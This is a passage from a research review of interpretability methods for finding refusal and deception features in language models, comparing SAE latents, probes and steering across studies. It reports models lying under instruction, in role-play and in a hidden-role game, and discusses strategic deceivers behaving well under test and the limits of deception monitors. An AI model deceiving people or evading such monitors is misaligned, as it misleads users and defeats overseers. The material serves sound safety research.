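It is also unclear from the labels what the shared latents represent. GPT-4 labeled one of them as responding to requests for malware and doxxing in the crime data, and to requests to transcribe attached media in the data on missing abilities. A general refusal latent could get both labels, because GPT-4 saw only the prompts and would describe what the refused ones had in common.

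When human annotators agreed with one another, they also agreed with the automatic refusal classifier on 96.3% of responses, so errors in judging refusals are unlikely to explain the results. The study also sorted the prompts into 18 subjects and found that each kind of refusal covers many of them, so the directions are less likely to differ only by topic. Neither control separates harm from refusal, because the harmful prompts could still differ from the benign ones in harm alone.

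In another control, the team rewrote prompts to keep their subject but invite a different kind of refusal. Some safety prompts became requests for abilities the model lacks, and directions from these rewrites raised the number of refusals citing missing abilities from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two other rewrites of safety prompts had no such effect, and three rewrites meant to invite safety refusals changed only four to seven responses, which could be chance. So at least one direction depends on the reason for refusing, not just the subject.

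### Comparing refusals at the same level of harm

Joad and colleagues report their most informative control in an appendix, where they computed directions from all four combinations of harm and response. The usual direction compares refused harmful prompts with answered benign ones. Its cosine with the direction for refusal among benign prompts was only about 0.10. Noise explains little of this, since two independent estimates of the benign-refusal direction had a cosine of 0.77. The team concludes that the usual direction is specific to the contrast between harmful and benign prompts rather than a generic refusal axis. That conclusion also applies to the latents, which the team selected with the same contrast.

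A fairer comparison is with the direction for refusal among harmful prompts, because each direction then comes from prompts of a single type. The cosine between these two directions was 0.28, so refusing a harmful request and refusing a harmless one seem to have only a little in common.

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, made a similar comparison in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model harmless tasks involving sensitive text, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas. The direction for refusing these tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the usual refusal direction at one middle layer, and it varied between tasks. Some of that similarity may come from harm rather than refusal, because the refused tasks contained alarming text and many of the answered ones did not. Both directions were also computed by subtracting the same average,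 which makes them more alike.

Maskey and colleagues also trained a probe to distinguish the two kinds of refusal. It was almost perfectly accurate from the first layer, but they caution that it may only have detected differences in wording between the datasets.

Refusals of harmless requests may not share a common direction. When Joad and colleagues estimated the benign-refusal direction on two datasets, the cosine between the estimates was only about 0.15. One estimate used just 23 refused prompts, so it may be noisy.

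The refusal labels may also be unreliable. For the steering tests, the team chose benign prompts, half of them labeled as refused by the unsteered model. Yet under the weakest steering toward refusal, Gemma refused only 20% to 29% of them. Steering toward refusal shouldn't reduce refusals, so some of the labels probably don't match what the model does when given the prompt again. Anyone repeating the comparison should sample several responses per prompt and measure how often the model refuses.

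### The wording of refusals

At the last token before a reply, the model is also choosing the reply's first word, so a feature that separates refusals at that token may represent only the opening phrase. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found such a latent in Qwen3-1.7B. The study compares 147 questions that the model refused to answer because of missing knowledge, not safety, with 402 that it answered wrongly.

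All 147 refusals were to questions about events after the model's training data ended, so a probe could detect the date instead of the decision to refuse. To check this, Kazei compared the refusals with wrong answers to questions from the same period. A probe on the activations was 9.6 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier that used only features of the question, so the activations contained additional information about the coming refusal.

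The latents behind this signal mostly track the tone and formality of a text. They include latents for hedging, official language, polite phrasing and apologies. One of them, latent 2191, promotes the word "As", and the model's refusals nearly always begin with "As of my knowledge cutoff". It fired on every refusal, but also on 49% of the wrong answers.

Kazei steered with latent 2191 on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. With enough steering, the most likely first word was one that opens a refusal on all 30. But only about a third of the full responses were refusals, and the rest went on to answer the question. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing its activations, had about the same effect. The latent therefore seems to produce the opening, while whether a full refusal follows depends on how the model continues.

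The apology latent fired on 97% of refusals, almost the same rate as latent 2191, but steering with it never produced an apology. However, Kazei didn't steer with every register latent. The SAE also came from the base version of the model and explained only about half of the variance in these activations, so other latents could still contribute to the decision to refuse.

Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, try to remove harm from the contrast by comparing refusals with two sets of negatives. They score each latent by

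$$\Delta = \mu_{\text{refusal}} - \max(\mu_{\text{neutral}}, \mu_{\text{harmful}})$$

Here $\mu$ is the latent's average activation over the tokens of refusals, of neutral answers, or of the model's own continuations of harmful prompts. The neutral answers remove latents for ordinary assistant language. The harmful continuations remove latents for dangerous subjects, which are also active when the model complies. For example, a weapons latent that averages 0.5 on refusals, 0 on neutral answers and 2 on harmful continuations scores −1.5. If the neutral answers were the only negatives, it would look like a refusal latent.

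This is clearly better than using a single set of negatives, but it makes the wording problem worse. The refusals are 16 combinations of four instructions and four fixed answers, so a latent for a phrase in those four answers can score highly. The base models in the main experiments also rarely refuse on their own. The score therefore selects latents that are active while a model reads or writes refusal text, which may not be the ones that lead it to refuse.

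Ding and colleagues used these latents together with a second set that supports the harmful continuation, using gradients to choose the second set separately for each prompt. On disguised harmful requests, suppressing the harmful-continuation latents alone mostly led to safe answers that weren't explicit refusals. Strengthening the refusal latents alone produced more refusals but left many harmful answers. Doing both raised the refusal rate of Qwen3.5-4B-Base from 3.7% to 63.7% and reduced harmful answers from 90.3% to 26.3%. Changing random latents had almost no effect.

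The different effects are evidence that the two sets have different roles. The paper also reports almost no overlap between the sets, but that is weaker evidence because the refusal score penalizes any latent that is active on harmful continuations.

### One mechanism or several

The angles between directions can't show whether refusal has one mechanism or several. Suppose each refusal direction has a cosine of 0.7 with one shared direction, and the remaining parts are orthogonal to each other. Two such directions will have a cosine of $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$, in the middle of the typical range that Joad and colleagues found. The shared direction could represent a common refusal mechanism or a property of the benign prompts that most of their contrasts share.

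Steering along nearly perpendicular directions can have the same effect. In Kazei's study, the direction of latent 2191 and the probe's direction were about 81 degrees apart, yet steering with either produced the same refusal openings. A direction only needs some component along the one that causes the effect, and stronger steering can make up for a small component.

Interventions provide better evidence that refusal involves several mechanisms. Joad and colleagues found that suppressing a safety refusal direction weakened refusals of harmful requests much more than refusals of requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. If all refusals depended on that direction, they should have weakened about equally. Maskey and colleagues found that suppressing the usual direction affected refusals of harmful requests more than refusals of harmless ones. But Joad and colleagues also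 found that suppressing one component weakened many kinds of refusal, so the mechanisms probably aren't fully separate.

The most plausible reading is that a model can arrive at a refusal in several ways, such as by detecting harm or missing information, and that these partly converge before it replies. It is less clear whether they converge on a decision to refuse or only on similar opening words. The difference matters because most of the forced openings in Kazei's result did not become refusals.

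A better screen could test whether different kinds of refusal share a mechanism. For each kind, researchers could use prompts that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, and vary the opening words independently of the decision. They could then select latents on some kinds of refusal and intervene on them in the others. If the same few latents controlled refusals with different causes and wording, that would be good evidence for a shared decision. If each set controlled only the kind of refusal it was selected on, the case for several mechanisms would be much stronger.

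## Deception features

Refusal is usually clear from a model's reply, but deception is harder to recognize because a false reply could also be a mistake, a joke, a line in a story or what the user asked for. A screen for deception features therefore needs examples that really are deceptive, which are hard to get.

### Why deception is hard to label

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. A strategic deceiver might behave well whenever it expects a test, so watching its behavior may not be enough to catch it. They argue that researchers don't yet have the labeled examples needed to check whether a detector works on strategic deception.

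Strategic deception is hard to distinguish from reflexive deception. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs to mislead an opponent. A model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice is probably more like the opossum. To find out, researchers would have to change the information the model has about the user and see whether its behavior changes to match.

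Role-play is another difficulty. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, the model plays a secret service agent whom the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the president that the documents were safe, but it also narrated its own rigid posture and unwavering expression, as in a novel. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often answered that an AI safety researcher would, but it rarely gave that answer for prompts from real applications. The reply to the president may therefore be fiction rather than an attempt to deceive.

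Prompts can also change what a model believes, so an answer that contradicts what the model says in a neutral context may not be a lie, though researchers often count it as one. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get Gemini to admit otherwise. If the prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, its claim to be Qwen was an error, not a lie. With the MASK prompts, by contrast, Gemini almost always identified itself correctly when told to stop role-playing.

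A model's written reasoning sometimes includes a plan to deceive, which is a good basis for labeling its response deceptive, but a probe tested only on such cases may just detect the words of the plan. Researchers can also fine-tune a model to hold a particular belief and conceal it, but they have to verify that it holds the belief. A contradiction between an agent's actions and its statements is better evidence of deception, although in realistic settings there are more possible innocent explanations for it.

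In practice, most researchers use substitutes, such as lies the model tells on instruction, lies it tells in character, and false statements that someone else wrote. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) used instructed lies to screen SAE latents. They asked models to judge factual statements as true or false, either as an honest assistant that must answer correctly or as a dishonest one that must answer incorrectly. They then ranked the latents by the difference in average activation between the two prompts, and some of the top latents were active almost exclusively under one of them.

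A neutral prompt produced nearly the same activations as the honest one, so the shift isn't just caused by adding words to the prompt. But every text in the deceptive set contained the words "dishonest", "deceptive" and "incorrectly", and a latent for any of these words would rank highly. The user had also asked for wrong answers, so the model wasn't deceiving the user. Long and colleagues didn't test whether changing the latents changes the answers.

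### Instructed and spontaneous lies

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) tests how well instructed lies represent spontaneous ones in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each prompt described a scenario and stated a fact, and the user asked about that fact. In the instructed set, the prompt told the model whether to deceive. In the spontaneous set, the prompt only gave the model a reason to deceive, and another model judged whether the reply was honest. The lies were either fabrications or omissions.

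Deception directions computed from replies in the spontaneous and instructed settings were partly similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. A probe trained on spontaneous deception also classified instructed replies with an average accuracy of 98% across honest and deceptive ones.

Probes transferred less well from instructed to spontaneous deception. The best probe trained on instructed deception was 89% accurate on spontaneous replies, compared with 93% for a probe trained on spontaneous replies. The gap was much larger when the probe also had to classify the type of deception. After training on instructed replies, it correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, but 99.5% of honest replies.

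Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, or that its noisier labels make a probe less likely to rely on quirks of one setting. A simpler explanation may be that a probe trained on instructed lies can learn to recognize the instruction, which is missing from the spontaneous deception dataset.

For steering, by contrast, the instructed fabrication direction worked better than the spontaneous one. Adding the instructed direction raised the average fabrication score on spontaneous prompts from 6 to 85 out of 100, while adding the spontaneous direction raised it only to 46. Subtracting the instructed direction turned 97% of spontaneous fabrications into honest replies, compared with 86% for the spontaneous direction and 35% for random ones. The most effective directions came from the last token before the reply, where a probe for spontaneous deception was only 53% accurate.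 Instructed lies may therefore be useful for finding directions that control deception, even where they produce poor detectors.

The study covers one model, and few of its spontaneous replies were fabrications. The judge agreed with a human rater on 85% of fabrication ratings and 82% of omission ratings. Another model wrote the scenarios, so some of the "spontaneous" lies may be role-play.

### Lie detectors and false personas

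In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) give probes a more demanding test. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says in its default assistant role, even when the statement fits a character the model is playing. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because a user reads the same falsehood whether or not the model is playing a character.

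The team wrote prompts for 15 personas whose beliefs conflict with the facts. Five are real-world (such as a flat-earther), five are fictional (such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*), and five are historical (such as a medieval physician). Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 questions twice, once in character and once as a helpful assistant. The first author checked the resulting 8,916 responses by hand.

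The team then tested eight linear probes from earlier work. In the first test, each answer followed the system prompt that had produced it. A probe could easily pass this test by detecting the prompt instead of whether the answer was true, because every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt. In the second test, the researchers therefore put both answers after the persona's prompt, so the conspiracy theorist says in one text that the Moon landing was real and in another that the government faked it.

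With a shared prompt, the true answer is also the one the model is less likely to give, and it breaks character. To separate these properties, the team built three more tests, each setting truth against one of the others.

- **Likelihood.** The model sees a game in which wrong answers earn points, with many rounds of wrong answers. The wrong answer to the next question is then far more likely than the right one.
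- **Persona belief.** The prompt introduces a character, Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and adds that the reply may agree or disagree with her.
- **Compliance.** The prompt requires an answer in square brackets. The true answer to 7 + 6 appears as (13), which breaks the rule, and the false one as [11], which follows it. Other examples require parentheses instead, so the type of bracket doesn't reveal the label.

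The table gives the results for Llama as AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones. One of the eight earlier probes appears in two versions.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
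| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Honest and deceptive characters | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
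| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes do well when the two answers being compared have separate prompts. When the answers share a prompt, the score of the probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions falls from 0.862 to 0.438, and that of the probe that uses "Did you lie?" falls from 0.901 to 0.328. In both probes' training data, the system prompt predicted the label. The score of the probe trained on replies that repeat or contradict the prompt hardly changed, and its true and false training examples shared prompts.

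Inserting an answer the model wouldn't have given isn't enough to cause these failures. When the team placed both answers under the ordinary assistant prompt, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991 and the probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions scored 0.819.

In the compliance results, seven of the eight earlier probes scored below 0.4, most far below. An AUROC of 0.03 means the probe almost always ranks a wrong answer in the right brackets above a right answer in the wrong brackets. The confounding formula allows for this reversal when a feature depends strongly on a property and the property switches sides. The eighth probe scored 0.956. The paper discounts that score because the probe is "continuously inverted", but the probe scored above 0.5 on three of the five tests, so its scores are better described as erratic.

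Using the right brackets is only a proxy for general compliance, and the pattern varies between models. On Gemma 3, for example, the probe trained on replies that repeat or contradict the prompt scored 0.989 on compliance.

### A probe trained against the confounds

The new probe in the last row is also a simple linear classifier. The researchers trained it on true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, some of them negated, and added questions whose prompt demands the wrong answer. For example, the prompt tells the model always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" counts as honest and "No" as deceptive, although "No" follows the prompt and is far more likely. A crossed design would include such examples, which most deception datasets lack.

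The researchers also tested the changes one at a time, starting from the earlier probe trained on plain true and false statements.

| Version of the probe | Shared prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original, read at the end of the statement | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Read at the marker that ends the turn | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Chat format added | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Wrong-answer questions added | 0.975 | 1.000 |

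Most of the improvement on the personas came from reading a different token, and nearly all of the improvement on compliance came from the wrong-answer questions. The probe's perfect scores on the three confound tests are unsurprising because the team designed the training data with these confounds in mind. The persona result is better evidence because the training data contained no personas. The probe did worst on characters from fiction. For the wizard from the *Harry Potter* world, its AUROC with a shared prompt was 0.892 on Llama and 0.693 on Gemma 3.

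Passing the three tests does not guarantee that a probe tracks truth. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on likelihood, persona belief and compliance, and 1.000 on the personas with separate prompts, but only 0.171 with a shared prompt. None of the three confounds explains this drop, so there is probably at least one more that the tests don't cover. The model may be answering the follow-up question in character. For example, if it is playing a flat-earther and has just said that the Earth is round, it might well answer that it lied.

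The new probe's developers acknowledge that it could have a similar, undiscovered weakness. They also tested only single replies under an explicit persona prompt, whereas models can drift into a persona over a long conversation.

### False alarms on harmless falsehoods

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two of these probes for false alarms, using the original Llama 3.3 70B versions. One was trained on honest and dishonest instructions, and the other on honest and deceptive characters. The test texts looked deceptive but involved no attempt to fool anyone, so any text a probe flagged counted as a false alarm.

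Both probes flagged 87% to 100% of the texts in four categories, including sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", and an actor reciting a character's lie. They flagged fewer than 36% of the texts in which the model translated or paraphrased a lie or spoke as an alien new to Earth. The probe trained on characters flagged 96% of the answers from a medieval peasant, while the other probe flagged 4%.

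The low rates may not be the probe's fault. In the published example, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, and the paraphrase is surrounded by ordinary explanation, which would lower a score averaged over the whole reply. The high rates are harder to excuse, because a probe that flags nearly all sarcasm is not detecting an intent to deceive. Gupta and colleagues caution, however, that other probes may behave differently.

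The two studies also use opposite labels. When a medieval character sincerely states a medieval error, von Klinski and colleagues count the statement as a lie, while Gupta and colleagues count it as honest. No probe can do well on both tests, so researchers have to decide whether they want to detect known falsehoods or attempts to mislead before they can judge a probe.

### Latents labeled as deception

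Another approach skips the contrast and searches an SAE's labels for words like "deception". *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a party game in which the model secretly leads the Fascist team. The other players ask which side it is on, and it wins only if they elect it president. All 38 models lied at least once, but each had only 2 to 30 trials, so the lying rates are very rough. The prompt told the models to play ruthlessly and care only about winning, so their lying may be better described as playing the game well.

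The models clearly did write false statements to win, so this matters less for the question about latents. In Gemma 2, latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not activate during most of these lies. Of the latents the team expected to activate, only one, labeled as secrecy in interactions, did so reliably. The team also steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 latents with deception-related labels, and it kept lying whether they turned the latents up or down. By contrast, steering with a latent for bananas could stop the model from mentioning bananas.

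This is good evidence against choosing deception latents by their automatic labels. Even an accurate label can lead to the wrong choice. For example, "deception and betrayal" is an accurate label for a latent that fires on stories of betrayal, but that latent represents the topic of deception, which Templeton and colleagues had already distinguished from the act of lying.

The result is much weaker evidence about whether SAEs contain latents for lying. DeLeeuw and colleagues looked only at latents with promising labels, and a useful latent could have an unrelated label or none. In the concealment screen, for example, the strongest latents fired on things like praise for the user's question. The failed steering is also inconclusive, because turning down a latent that is already inactive during a lie should change little, and if the latent is active, other latents could still sustain the lie.

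The paper also reports a more successful analysis that ignored labels. The team gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and compared the latents active when it made the trade with those active when it refused. The two groups separated clearly in plots. However, making an illegal trade isn't the same as lying about it, so the analysis did not compare lies with honest replies. The top latents had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns", probably because only one group of replies contained trades.

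Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested SAEs more directly in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They trained probes on either Gemma-2-27B's ordinary activations or the 131,072 latents of an SAE at the same layer. They used fabrications, omissions and exaggerations from one dataset for training, and four other kinds of lie for testing. The table gives AUROCs for a simple linear probe. The last two columns are for probes trained and tested on the same kind of lie.

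| Kind of lie | Activations, transferred | SAE, transferred | Activations, same lie | SAE, same lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Giving wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The SAE makes little difference in any row. Both kinds of probe transfer badly, and both do much better when trained on the same kind of lie they are tested on. The same-lie probes also had the advantage of reading a follow-up question about whether the reply was deceptive, but the transferred probes still scored only 0.41 to 0.58 when Moustafa and colleagues gave them that question too. So the SAE latents seem to keep most of the usable information about these lies, and the main obstacle is generalizing from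 one kind of lie to another. The probes used the whole dictionary, so we can't tell from this result whether any single latent would detect lies well.

### One kind of deception or several

Poor transfer could mean that models represent different kinds of deception differently. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) support this view in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They wrote pairs of honest and dishonest instructions for 16 types of deception, including bluffs, white lies, evasion and concealment. For each pair, they placed each instruction before the same factual statements and trained a probe on Gemma-2-9B to tell which instruction had been used. They then tested all the probes on ten deception datasets.

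A probe with generic instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, which the team chose on separate validation data, reached 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 types for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

That last figure is too high because the team picked each winning probe after seeing the test results. When they instead chose the winner using half of each dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the choice isn't just luck. In another test, the team generated new examples of each type and checked whether the matching probe detected them. The matching probe beat the generic one for 12 of the 16 types but was among the top three probes for only eight.

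The deception probes formed four groups, one of which contained only the probe for counterfeiting, so there don't seem to be 16 separate mechanisms. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97. Probes for harmless instructions, such as telling a joke or playing a role, formed a separate group, which suggests that the deception probes share something beyond a response to unusual instructions.

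Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and token choices, and found that the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. They conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than particular content. But the instructions would matter just as much if the probes had learned their wording, because the instruction was the only thing that differed between the honest and deceptive training texts.

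Some failures that look like evidence for several kinds of deception may come from a shared confound, which is whether the model complies with its prompt. In one test, the prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. The generic probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

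Compliance might also explain the worst results in the study by Moustafa and colleagues. When a Mistral model falsely denied knowing how to do something hazardous, a linear probe had an AUROC of only 0.13 or 0.14, depending on the layer. Safety training encourages such denials, so a probe that tracks compliance would rate them as more honest than truthful admissions. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

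Even so, the type of lie in the training data matters. Moustafa and colleagues trained separate probes on fabrications, exaggerations and omissions, and no type was best for all four test sets. Training on all three together was never best. The evidence so far fits a partly shared signal, as in Luikham's cosines of about 0.5, plus situation-specific signals.

### Using imperfect probes as monitors

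As with harmful requests, a monitor can rely on cues that usually accompany deception as long as the pattern holds. Most of the earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on the persona answers with separate prompts, as they would occur in practice.

Suppose that one reply in 1,000 is deceptive and that a probe has an AUROC of 0.90, with normally distributed scores that have the same variance for honest and deceptive replies. If its threshold is set to flag 1% of honest replies, it will flag about 30% of deceptive ones. In a million replies, that is about 300 deceptive replies and 10,000 honest ones. Only about 3% of the flagged replies would be deceptive, which is far too few to justify punishing a user or shutting down a model. But a team that can read only 1% of replies would find about 30 times as many deceptive ones by reading the highest-scoring replies as by reading at random.

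How strong the evidence for a probe must be therefore depends on what people do with its alarms. Gupta and colleagues accept that behavioral evidence alone can justify monitoring and further investigation, and require causal evidence only for uses such as high-reliability safety cases. Smith and colleagues similarly think a detector with any signal could help, but want evidence that it works on strategic deception before anyone relies on it for a costly decision such as pausing deployment.

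Developers are more likely to detect deception if they choose the kind that worries them most and test probes on realistic examples of it. They should also test the probes on the model they intend to monitor. Natarajan and colleagues report that an earlier probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions scored above 0.96 at detecting deliberate underperformance on tests, while their own version for Gemma-2-9B scored 0.518.

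A deception probe's false alarms are easier to measure than its misses. A developer can run the probe on ordinary conversations, including fiction, sarcasm and games, and have people read what it flags. Measuring how often it misses strategic deception would require confirmed examples of such deception, which researchers don't have. The absence of flags is therefore weak evidence that a model is honest, though a flag is still a reason to investigate.
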